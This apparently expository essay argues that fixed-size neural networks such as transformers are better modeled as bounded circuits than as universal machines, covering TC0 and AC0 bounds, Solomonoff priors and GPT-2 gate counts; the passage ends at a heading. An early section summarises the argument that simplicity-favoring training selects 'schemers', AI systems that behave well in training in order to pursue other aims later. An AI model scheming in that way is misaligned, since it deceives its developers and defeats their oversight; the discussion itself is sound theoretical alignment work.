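# Fixed-size neural networks as bounded circuits rather than universal machines

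## Turing machines, Boolean circuits and the dispute over trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly changes the parameters by small amounts to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and every input goes through the same sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Computer science has two standard pictures that seem to fit a trained network. In one, the parameters are a program and the network's architecture is the general-purpose computer that runs it. In the other, the whole network is a circuit, a finite arrangement of gates that signals pass through once from input to output.

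The choice matters for predicting the goals of AI systems. Several different goals may all produce good behavior during training, and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) want to know which of them training selects. Some of their arguments appeal to simplicity. One concerns "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. Nearly any final goal could motivate a schemer, including very simple ones, whereas a system that sincerely does what its developers want needs one particular goal, which takes longer to specify. According to this argument, if training favors what is simple, it favors schemers. The argument needs a measure of simplicity, and the best-developed one, the length of the shortest program that does the job, comes from the program picture.

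Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument. One of their objections is that the literature on scheming draws on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs programs by their length and that no physical computer could carry out. "Neural nets look nothing like this," they write, and Belrose also debated the point with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. By contrast, *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* treats a network's possible parameter settings as programs, and the network itself as a reasonable approximation of a universal computer with limited computing power. *Musings on the Speed Prior* examines whether a preference for less computation would favor a model that reports what it has worked out over one that imitates what a human would say. It measures computation both by the running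 time of Turing machines and by the size and depth of circuits.

A very short program can run for an enormous time, but a circuit needs a separate gate for every operation it performs. An argument that depends on short, slow programs therefore has to be revised if trained networks are circuits of bounded size.

### Turing machines and universal machines

A Turing machine is a model of computation with a finite table of rules and, for memory, an unlimited tape divided into cells. At any time, the machine is at one cell and in one of finitely many internal states. At each step, it reads the symbol in its cell. That symbol and the current state determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

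The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A Turing machine for parity needs two working states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" at the left end of the string, moves right one cell at a time, and switches state whenever it reads a 1. At the first blank cell it writes 0 if it is in "even" or 1 if it is in "odd", then halts. On the four bits 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and writes 1. Its table has six rules, one for each combination of the two states and three symbols (0, 1 and blank). The same six rules work for strings of any length, and only the number of steps changes.

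A universal machine is a single Turing machine that can run any other. Each rule table is finite, so one can number all possible tables. The universal machine takes a number i and an input x, reconstructs table i, and carries out its rules on x. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode the tables. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough memory and steps.

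A universal machine must be able to run programs that never halt on some inputs. To see why, suppose that every program halted on every input and that one of them could run all the others. Then one could write a program that takes a number x, runs program x on input x, and adds one to the result. This program would give a different answer from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so it could not be on the list, which was supposed to contain every program. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine in every case whether a program will run forever.

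### Boolean circuits and circuit families

A Boolean circuit has no tape and no loops, so it always finishes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), defines a circuit as a finite set of gates, ordered so that every wire runs from an earlier gate to a later one. The input bits are at one end, a single output gate is at the other, and each gate between them applies a logical operation to the bits that reach it. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

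A Boolean circuit can compute the parity of four bits with a small tree of three exclusive-ors. An exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1, and it takes four gates: an OR of the two bits, an AND of the two bits, a NOT applied to that AND, and a final AND of the OR and NOT outputs. The first exclusive-or combines bits one and two, the second combines bits three and four, and the third combines their results. For 1011, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the circuit outputs 1, as the Turing machine does. The circuit has twelve gates, not counting the inputs, and a depth of six.

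This circuit cannot accept a fifth bit. Turing machines take inputs of every length, so theorists compare them with a circuit family, an infinite sequence with one circuit for each input length n. For parity, the circuit for n bits is a tree of n − 1 exclusive-ors, with 4(n − 1) gates and a depth of about three times the base-2 logarithm of n.

The definition of a circuit family doesn't specify how the circuits are produced. A family is uniform if one simple program can take any n and print the circuit for n bits. The parity trees are uniform because a few lines of code can lay out a tree with any number of leaves. A non-uniform family may have an unrelated circuit for each input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider only uniform families, and this restriction significantly affects what the word "circuit" implies.

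### The ladder of complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources they need grow with n. Growth is "polynomial" if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n squared. Five classes matter for neural networks, and each contains the one above it in the table.

| Class | What it allows | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
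| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which report whether more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size; gates take two inputs | Composing a long list of shuffles of five objects |
| Logarithmic space | A Turing machine whose working memory grows with the logarithm of n | Following arrows through a network in which each node has one outgoing arrow |
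| Polynomial time (P) | A Turing machine whose number of steps is polynomial in n | Working out the output of a circuit from its wiring diagram and its input |

A constant-depth circuit can add two numbers, even though a carry can travel their whole length. A carry reaches a given position exactly when some earlier position produces one and every position between passes it along. That condition is one large OR of ANDs, which a circuit can check for all positions at once.

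Parity has no such shortcut in AC0. A shallow circuit can list every pattern with an odd number of ones, give each pattern its own AND gate, and join the gates with an OR. That takes eight AND gates for four bits and 2^99 for a hundred. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that the number of gates grows exponentially at any fixed depth. Majority gates remove this difficulty. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1, for any k. The number of ones is odd if it is at least 1 and not at least 2, or at least 3 and not at least 4, and so on. A circuit that checks these cases in parallel has depth four for any number of bits, and needs 201 gates for a hundred bits.

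So TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. The classes above TC0 are believed, but not known, to be larger still. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 contains all of P as an open question. Complexity theory has changed quickly since then. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, and *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of those that bear on theoretical computer science, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-space computation. None of the catalogue's headings mentions a separation between TC0, NC1, logarithmic space and P.

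The shuffling problem shows why most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ. The task is to take a long list of even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce) and find the single permutation that results from performing them all in order. A Turing machine does this with the parity loop, using sixty states, one for each even permutation, where parity used two. A circuit of logarithmic depth does it with the parity tree, combining neighbors in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Nobody has found a counterpart to the counting trick, which works for parity because the order of the bits is irrelevant, whereas performing shuffles in a different order can give a different result.

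A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 makes this problem complete for NC1, meaning that a trivial rewriting of the input turns any other problem in the class into it (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). If a constant-depth family of majority circuits could solve the shuffles, all of NC1 would therefore lie in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* has to assume explicitly that no such family exists. Barrington's theorem also shows that NC1 consists of exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant width can solve (*Topology inside NC$^1$*, 2026). These long, narrow circuits carry a fixed number of bits through many steps, roughly like a loop with a small memory and unlike a network with few layers and a wide input.

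### Why "circuit" does not mean "weaker"

A Turing machine can evaluate any single circuit by holding its whole wiring diagram in its rules, but some circuit families solve problems that no Turing machine can. The class P/poly includes such problems because it contains every problem that some polynomial-size circuit family solves, whether or not the family is uniform.

Every problem in P can be solved by a family of polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. A Turing machine that runs for T steps can touch at most about T cells, so a circuit can simulate the run in T layers, each computing the contents of those cells from the layer before. The number of gates is proportional to T squared, which is polynomial in the input length if T is.

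P/poly also contains problems that no Turing machine can solve. In one such problem, the Turing machines are numbered, and the answer for an input string of length n is "yes" if machine n halts when started on a blank tape and "no" otherwise. A Turing machine that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem, so none exists. But a circuit family can solve it with only two gates per circuit. If machine n halts, the circuit for length n computes "the first bit is 1 or it is not", which is always 1. If machine n does not halt, the circuit computes "the first bit is 1 and it is not", which is always 0. Choosing between the two circuits takes one bit of information for each length. No algorithm can make that choice correctly for every length, but the definition of a non-uniform family does not require one.

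Uniformity closes this loophole by requiring a program that prints the right circuit for each n. The size limit excludes most functions even without uniformity. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need circuits with roughly 2ⁿ/n gates. At a hundred bits that is more than 10²⁸, so P/poly leaves out nearly every function. Most theorists also expect it to leave out the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A proof would show that P differs from NP. There was no such proof as of 25 November 2026, though Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thought one was "not far".

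Anyone who says that a neural network is "only a circuit" still has to specify which limits the claim relies on, because a bound on depth, a bound on size, a uniformity condition and a single fixed input length have different consequences.

### Description length and the universal prior

A prior is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code, and any such code yields a prior in which each hypothesis has the weight 2 to the minus its length. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to use programs for a universal machine as the code. In the resulting universal prior, a program's weight is the chance that a series of coin flips would produce its bits, which is 1 in 1,024 for a ten-bit program and about 1 in a million for a twenty-bit program. The weight does not depend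 on running time, so a short program that needs a billion years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

This prior is attractive because it is broad. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor built on it converges to the right probabilities on data from any source that a Turing machine could simulate. The same breadth makes the predictor impossible to compute. The proof is similar to the add-one argument above. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most one half.

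The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any two such machines can imitate each other, so the shortest program for a given string on one exceeds the shortest on the other by at most a constant, the length of the imitating program. Defenders of the prior take this as a sign that it is objective. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, one can make the constant arbitrarily large by choosing the machines. He concludes that for any computable prediction method, someone could choose a universal machine and a limit on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The claim that a trained network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore has content only if its defender specifies the code and shows that training favors what is short in that code.

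Parity shows how much the length of a function's description depends on the code. Written as a Turing machine, parity is among the simplest functions, with six rules that work for inputs of every length. Written gate by gate, the tree for a million bits has about four million entries, and each entry must also name the gates it takes input from.

### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, a transformer takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sequence of vectors then passes through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts.

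The first part of the layer is attention, which moves information between positions. From each position's current vector, the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position it may look at, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the network uses these weights to average the values. Suppose the tokens are 1, 0, 1, 1, each value is simply the bit, and the last position weights all four equally. The average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the number of tokens, four, gives the count of ones, three. Attention can therefore count if the network stores its numbers precisely enough to distinguish neighboring averages. The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately.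 Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector.

In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the final position's vector determines the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In the mathematical analysis, the input length n may grow without limit, but a real model has a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

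The number of layers does not depend on the input. Four tokens and forty thousand tokens go through the same layers, and the longer input only makes each layer wider. Theorists therefore compare a forward pass with constant-depth circuits, and known results place it inside TC0 when the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Text generation adds a loop, which neither the network nor the circuit contains. The model appends each new token to its input and runs again, so each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. The tokens that a model generates in this way before it answers are its chain of thought.

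## Turning one trained network into one finite circuit

The conversion turns a trained network, a maximum input length and a number format into a list of gates. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released with public weights in 2019, is a convenient example. It is a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the description published with the download, it has 124 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens.

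### From tokens and weights to gates

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so the first step is to fix the input length, here at 1,024 tokens. Sixteen bits are enough to encode any of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, because 2^16 is 65,536, so the whole input takes 16,384 bits. Some codes go unused, so there are only 50,257^1024 possible full-length inputs, or about 2^15992. One unused code can serve as padding, which lets the same circuit accept shorter texts.

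At 16 bits each, GPT-2's weights take up 1.98 × 10⁹ bits, or 248 megabytes, so this architecture allows at most about 2^(2 × 10⁹) distinct networks. A designer can treat the weight bits as extra inputs, which gives one circuit for every network with this architecture, or as constants, which gives a circuit for GPT-2 alone. Using constants takes fewer gates because multiplying by a known number can be simpler than using the full multiplier that an unknown number requires. Multiplying a binary number by 5, for example, takes a single addition, of the number to a copy of itself shifted left two places. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes a chip design in which reloadable weights need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as hard-wired ones, plus storage for the weights.

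Engineers have begun to build hard-wired language models. Taalas offers a chip hard-wired with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip can run no other model, although its context length is adjustable and small add-on weights can fine-tune it. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that encodes the weights of a much larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, entirely in the layout of the metal wires. A chip that generates text still needs memory for the earlier tokens, and it reuses the same gates for each new token, whereas the Boolean circuit has a separate copy of the gates for every use.

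A forward pass consists mostly of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies a weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Each multiply-add has a fixed number of input and output bits, so a block of gates can compute it. The same is true of the exponentials, divisions and square roots in the rest of the network.

The specification has to include the order of the additions, because rounding can make the result depend on it. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and then 101. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) notes this effect for the floating-point totals that AI chips keep. The same weights can therefore give slightly different functions on different hardware, and the conversion has to pick one of them.

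The last step is to stack the layers, connecting each layer's output wires to the next layer's input wires. After the final layer, a tree of comparisons finds the token with the highest of the 50,257 scores and outputs its 16-bit code.

Some networks need no conversion because they are trained directly as logic gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns both the type of each two-input gate and the wiring between gates. It recognizes handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy using 8,000 gates, far fewer than GPT-2 needs.

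### The size and depth of GPT-2's circuit

OpenVINO's *gpt-2*, a specification sheet from a software toolkit for running networks, lists 293 billion arithmetic operations for a pass over 1,024 tokens. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so this is about 147 billion multiply-adds, or 143 million per token. The architecture accounts for nearly all of them. For each token, the 12 layers take 85 million multiply-adds, one per weight. Scoring the vocabulary takes another 39 million (50,257 times 768), and attention over 1,024 positions adds 19 million.

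Published gate counts for one multiply-add vary with the number format and with how much of the operation they include. Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models*, estimate 584 gates for a 16-bit multiplication alone. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) has a formula for the complete multiply-add and gives 2,208 gates for 8-bit inputs with a 32-bit running total. For 16-bit inputs, the same formula gives about 3,000. The highest of these counts are in *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a library of gate-level circuits for cryptography, where Archer, Arribas Abril, Lu and colleagues list about 44,900 gates for a 64-bit multiplication and about 15,600 for a 64-bit addition, both with full standard rounding.

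| Operation | Gates each | Gates for a 1,024-token pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication alone | 584 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Multiply-add, 8-bit inputs, 32-bit total | 2,208 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Multiply-add, 16-bit inputs, 32-bit total | about 3,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Multiplication and addition, 64-bit | about 60,500 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The third row fits GPT-2 at 16 bits best, giving about 4 × 10¹¹ gates per token and 4 × 10¹⁴ for the full context. Each token also requires about 184,000 evaluations of exponentials and other nonlinear functions. Even at 200,000 gates each, more than the cryptographic library's 64-bit division takes, these would add less than a tenth to the total. Hard-wiring the weights would reduce the total, perhaps severalfold.

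The circuit's depth depends on which operations must wait for others. Adding up 768 products in pairs takes ten rounds, and each of GPT-2's 12 layers contains several such sums in sequence, for very roughly 120 rounds of addition per layer. The 64-bit addition circuit in *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits* is 235 AND gates deep. With that circuit, the additions alone would put some 340,000 AND gates on the longest path through all 12 layers, though faster adders would make the path much shorter. Most of the rounds depend on the width of the vectors, which is the same for any input. Only the sums over positions would need an extra round each time the context length doubled.

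### How few functions the network can reach

Four input bits can form 16 inputs. A function with a one-bit answer assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, such functions. GPT-2 has about 10^4814 full-length inputs, so there are about 2^(10^4814) functions from those inputs to a one-bit answer. Different settings of the weights can produce at most 2^(2 × 10⁹) of them. That is at most about 1 in 2^(10^4814), because subtracting 2 × 10⁹ from an exponent of about 10^4814 barely changes it.

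Shannon's counting argument gives a similar result for circuits of any design and does not involve weights. In the version in the University of Washington's *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments*, a circuit has s gates. Each gate is either an AND, OR or NOT that takes its inputs from among the s gates, which allows at most 3s² choices, or one of the n input bits or two constants. There are therefore at most (3s² + n + 2)^s circuits, which is fewer than 2^(3s log s), with the logarithm in base 2. Each circuit computes one function, so circuits of this size cannot compute more functions than that. Even with 2ⁿ/(4n) gates, they can compute at most 1 in 2^(2^(n−2)) of the Boolean functions of n bits.

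For n = 16,384, that limit is about 10^4927 gates. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) pair Shannon's bound with a theorem Oleg Lupanov proved in 1965, that slightly more than 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function of n bits. Increasing the circuit size about fourfold is therefore enough to go from computing almost none of these functions to computing all of them. GPT-2's circuit is more than 4,900 orders of magnitude smaller than either size.

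The difference between the two counts also matters for priors. With s at 4 × 10¹⁴, Shannon's bound allows about 2^(6 × 10¹⁶) circuits, whereas GPT-2's weights can specify only 2^(2 × 10⁹) networks. An arbitrary circuit of GPT-2's size may therefore need some thirty million times as many bits to write down as GPT-2 does. GPT-2 needs so few because its circuit is extremely repetitive. It applies the same weights at all 1,024 positions, and every multiply-add has the same internal wiring.

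Universal approximation theorems don't contradict this, because they let the size of the network depend on the function. In their classic form, they state that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and for any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin. For an arbitrary function of n bits, the standard construction uses one hidden unit for each input whose answer is 1, which can mean 2ⁿ units. The theorems therefore don't imply that a network with 124 million parameters can approximate every function, and the counting argument shows that it can't.

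The count is a poor guide to useful abilities, because nearly all functions on 16,384 bits are patternless tables that nobody could write down or want to compute. It also doesn't distinguish circuits from programs. A universal machine limited to program files of 248 megabytes can run at most 2^(2 × 10⁹) programs, so it can compute no larger a share of the functions than GPT-2's architecture could. The two can compute different sets of functions, however, because programs can run for any length of time and GPT-2 always makes one pass through the same 12 layers.

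### Generating text within a finite window

A model generates text by running this circuit repeatedly. Suppose it always appends the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) and, once the window is full, drops the oldest token to make room. The text in the window then determines the next token, and therefore the next window. This makes the model a finite-state machine, meaning it has finitely many possible states and a fixed rule that leads from each to the next. Its states are the possible windows, and GPT-2 has about 10^4814 of them.

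Such a machine must either halt or repeat itself. If the model hasn't produced its end-of-text token after more steps than there are possible windows, some window must have occurred twice, so the model will repeat the same cycle forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable. One method is to run two copies from the same prompt, one at twice the speed of the other. Either the faster copy produces the end-of-text token, or the two copies eventually hold the same window at the same moment, which proves that the model is in a loop.

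None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem, because a Turing machine can keep using more tape. The guarantee is of little practical use, since no physical process could carry out 10^4814 steps.

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the model picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. They prove that any such model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on its present state. The chain has about T^K states. Nearly all of its transition probabilities are zero, because from any full window the model can move only to the T windows that drop the first token and add one at the end.

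They illustrate this with a tiny model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 14 states (two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three). They trained it on a 40-digit sequence in which each digit depends on the parity of the previous three. Suppose a greedy model follows such a rule perfectly, appending 1 when the sum of the three digits is odd and 0 when it is even. From 001 it moves to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. From 010 it alternates with 101, and 000 and 111 each lead to themselves. The starting window determines which of these four cycles the model stays in.

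Random choice removes this permanent memory of the prompt. Zekri and colleagues prove that if every token always has some positive probability, the chain settles into one long-run distribution over windows, whatever the starting text. How fast it settles depends on "temperature", a setting that makes the choice more random when raised. The tiny model took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At 0.2, which is close to greedy, it had not settled after a million steps.

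Zekri and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence is much less informative for real models. It depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in K steps. For every K tokens, the bound on the distance from the long-run distribution is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. They use an ε of one in a million in one illustration, but a full window in GPT-2 has about 10^4814 possible successors after K steps. The probabilities of these successors sum to one, so the smallest probability is at most about 10^−4814. With an ε that small, the bound guarantees nothing about any run that could actually take place. The theorem also assumes that none of these probabilities is zero, but a computer rounds sufficiently small probabilities to exactly zero.

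Zekri and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds for any model that predicts the next token from a finite window, whatever its architecture. It therefore doesn't distinguish a transformer from a lookup table. It does show that if a model recomputes everything from the text in its window, that text is all the working memory it carries from one step to the next. For GPT-2 this is 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, and even a window of 256,000 tokens holds about half a megabyte.

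### One finite function belongs to every class

Results such as "transformers are in TC0" are about circuit families, and GPT-2 by itself is not a family. Ignoring this difference makes membership in such classes trivial. We can build a family from GPT-2's circuit for 16,384 input bits, restricted to a single output bit, by adding a circuit that always outputs 0 for each other input length. No circuit in this family is deeper than GPT-2's or has more than 4 × 10¹⁴ gates, so the family satisfies the definition of AC0. It is also uniform, since one program can store GPT-2's circuit and print the constant-0 circuit for every other length.

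The same trick works for any function on a fixed number of bits, including the parity of exactly 16,384 bits, even though parity as a family is outside AC0. It also works for a finite table of answers to the halting problem. Membership in a class therefore gives no information about a single finite function. Saying that GPT-2 is not Turing-complete is equally uninformative, because no single finite function is Turing-complete.

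The theorems let the input length n grow without limit, so stating one requires deciding what else changes with n. GPT-2 stores one learned position vector for each of its 1,024 positions and none beyond them, so an idealized version needs a rule for producing more, as well as a rule for the precision. Different choices give different families, which can belong to different classes (the next section covers the bounds). A theorem about a family is informative about an actual network to the extent that the network behaves like the family on longer and longer inputs, or that the proof gives explicit numbers for the network's own size.

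### Laptops are finite too

An obvious objection is that finite memory shouldn't disqualify a neural network from being called universal, because it doesn't disqualify a laptop. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^(1.3 × 10¹¹) possible memory states. Without outside input, it too must eventually halt or repeat itself, and for inputs of bounded length and a bounded running time, a Boolean circuit could do everything it does. Yet computer scientists call laptops universal, and the description is useful because it lets us correctly predict that a laptop can run a program its designers never thought of.

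The objection works against any argument based on finiteness alone. A better reply is to compare how the two machines use their finite resources.

A laptop's processor is a fixed circuit, but it treats its program as data, so loading a different file makes it do something else. Neural networks have two counterparts to this. A graphics processor can load new weights, but if the architecture stays the same, every set of weights specifies a computation with the same number of steps. A prompt can also act as a program, because the model may follow instructions in it. Circuits can have this kind of generality too. A large enough circuit can take the wiring diagram of any sufficiently small circuit as part of its input and evaluate it, but its own size and depth limit which circuits it can evaluate.

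A laptop program that runs out of space can often continue unchanged after the owner plugs in a larger disk. A Turing machine's unlimited tape is a sensible idealization of this, because the program does not depend on where the memory ends. In GPT-2, by contrast, the window limit is part of the trained network, and extending it requires parameters that training never produced. The difference is smaller for models that compute position vectors by a formula, since these accept longer windows, though they may not use them well.

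The number of steps that one input can trigger matters most for the dispute over priors. On a laptop, a program of a few dozen characters can search for a number with some property and run for a second or a year, depending on when it finds one. GPT-2's circuit evaluates the same 4 × 10¹⁴ gates for every input, however short or hard the question is, and then stops. A laptop that performs 10¹¹ multiply-adds per second could do the arithmetic of an entire pass in about a second and a half, and then continue working on the same problem.

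Most programs on a laptop finish without using all of its memory, so an idealization with unlimited memory predicts their behavior well. A forward pass uses all of its limited steps every time it runs, so an idealization with unlimited steps would be wrong about any problem that needs more. A circuit is therefore the right idealization for a single pass. When a network generates text in a loop, the number of steps is no longer fixed in advance, and the case for treating it as a circuit depends on what the network can store and how reliably it can use it.

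## What a single pass through a fixed-depth network can compute

Which problems a transformer can solve in a single pass as the input length n grows depends on the precision of its numbers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if the precision grows with the logarithm of n, a single pass can solve only problems in uniform TC0. If the precision is constant, it can solve only problems in AC0. Both results are upper bounds, so showing that a transformer can solve a particular problem requires a separate construction.

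### Building a layer out of threshold gates

The TC0 proof works because logarithms are small enough that a circuit can compute any function of c log n bits with a lookup table of polynomial size. With base-2 logarithms, the table has 2^(c log n) = n^c entries. The circuit needs a NOT gate for each input bit, an AND gate for each entry, which outputs 1 only on that entry's input, and an OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates of the entries where that bit should be 1. Its depth is three, whatever the function is. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function takes 20 bits and the circuit has about a million AND gates.

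In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the vector at each position has c log n bits, so a lookup table can compute any step that involves only one or two positions. One table turns a token and its position into a vector. Another takes the vectors at two positions and gives the attention score between them, including the exponential that softmax applies. A third divides a score by the total of all scores and multiplies the result by a value, and a fourth computes the whole feed-forward part.

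The remaining steps in each layer are two sums over all n positions: the total of the scores and the weighted sum of the values. Merrill and Sabharwal convert the floating-point numbers to whole numbers with polynomially many bits, add them exactly, and round once at the end. The circuit needs threshold gates for this addition. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, and it can be built from majority gates.

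A constant-depth circuit can add 1,024 numbers by cutting each number into blocks of ten bits and adding up each block separately. One wire runs from the lowest bit of a block to a threshold gate, two wires from the next bit, four from the next, and so on. The number of wires that carry a 1 is the total of that block over all 1,024 numbers. This total is less than 1,024 × 1,024, so about a million threshold gates, one for each possible value, are enough to find it. It has at most 20 bits, so it overlaps only with the total of the next block. Writing the totals of the even-numbered blocks side by side gives one long number, and the odd-numbered blocks give another. The circuit can add these two in constant depth by checking all the carries at once. To add n numbers, it uses blocks of log n bits, and the depth stays the same.

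Each layer uses three tables of depth 3 and two sums of depth D, so its depth is 9 + 2D. The initial table adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For 12 layers, the depth is 111 + 24D. The formula does not include the input length.

This shows that a suitable circuit exists for every n, but a non-uniform family can solve even undecidable problems. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also show that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuits. The machine pads every table and sum with unused gates so that all copies have the same size. It can then calculate any gate's number from the layer and position, without storing what it has already printed.

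The proof gives no useful numbers for a real network. In GPT-2, the vector at one position has 768 16-bit numbers, or 12,288 bits. A lookup table for a function of one such vector would have 2^12288 entries, about 10^3699, whereas the arithmetic circuit in the previous section has 4 × 10¹⁴ gates. The theorem describes how the required depth and size grow with n, and it allows a polynomial such as n^1229.

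Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because each pass has few steps that must run in sequence, which also makes the circuit shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also mention that the limit might help learning by narrowing the set of hypotheses, but say they have no evidence for this.

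### Why more precise numbers are not enough

Chiang (2025), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the bound from logarithmically many bits per number to polynomially many. With n² bits per number, for example, a network reading an input of length 1,000 would store a million bits in each number. Lookup tables are useless at that size, so Chiang built circuits for the arithmetic itself. TC0 circuits can multiply or divide two numbers with polynomially many bits, and can multiply n such numbers together.

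That last ability lets the circuit compute the exponentials in softmax. To compute e^x, the circuit writes x as k ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2. Then e^x is 2^k times e^r. Multiplying by 2^k only changes the exponent of a floating-point number, and a power series for e^r needs about as many terms as there are bits of precision. The circuit can compute all the terms at once and add them.

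The sums over positions need a new method, because an exponent with polynomially many bits can describe a number too long to write out. Chiang's circuit groups the summands by size, with a wide gap between one group and the next. The largest group total determines the result, though the sign of the second-largest total may decide which way to round.

Chiang also proves a version without a limit on precision. It covers softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers and answer "yes" if the final output is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the output is always at least 2^(−n^k) away from zero, for some fixed k, the transformer solves a problem in TC0. A single pass could get beyond TC0 only by basing its answer on even smaller differences, and adding polynomially many digits is not enough to do that.

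### Sums that get stuck

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under this limit and with rounding after every addition, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, even if the vectors' dimension grows polynomially with the input length.

Rounding can make a sum wrong in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. If you start from zero and repeatedly add 1, the total is correct up to 256. The next total should be 257, but that needs nine binary digits. It lies halfway between the two nearest available numbers, 256 and 258, and rounds to 256. The total therefore stays at 256, even after adding a thousand ones.

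A running total that gets stuck because of rounding cannot count, or even track whether a count is odd or even. Li and colleagues treat the total as a finite-state machine whose states are the representable numbers. Rounded addition preserves order, meaning that if a ≤ b, then a + y ≤ b + y after rounding. A machine for parity has to switch between two states each time it reads a 1. If those states were numbers a < b, reading a 1 would take a to b and b to a, reversing their order, which rounded addition can't do. Automata that never cycle in this way are called "counter-free", and a classical theorem implies that AC0 circuits can simulate all of them.

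The TC0 result also has a gap related to the order of rounding. Merrill and Sabharwal, and Chiang, assume that the network adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once, but Li and colleagues object that hardware rounds along the way. They prove that the TC0 bound still holds for logarithmic precision with rounding after every addition if the numbers are fixed-point, meaning the binary point is always in the same place. They leave open the floating-point case and the case where the additions form a tree instead of a chain.

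Threshold gates are necessary only for averaging. If each position instead copies information only from the position with the highest score, attention needs no sums, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a single pass then stays within AC0 at any precision, as long as the numbers are fractions.

### Padding the input with blank tokens

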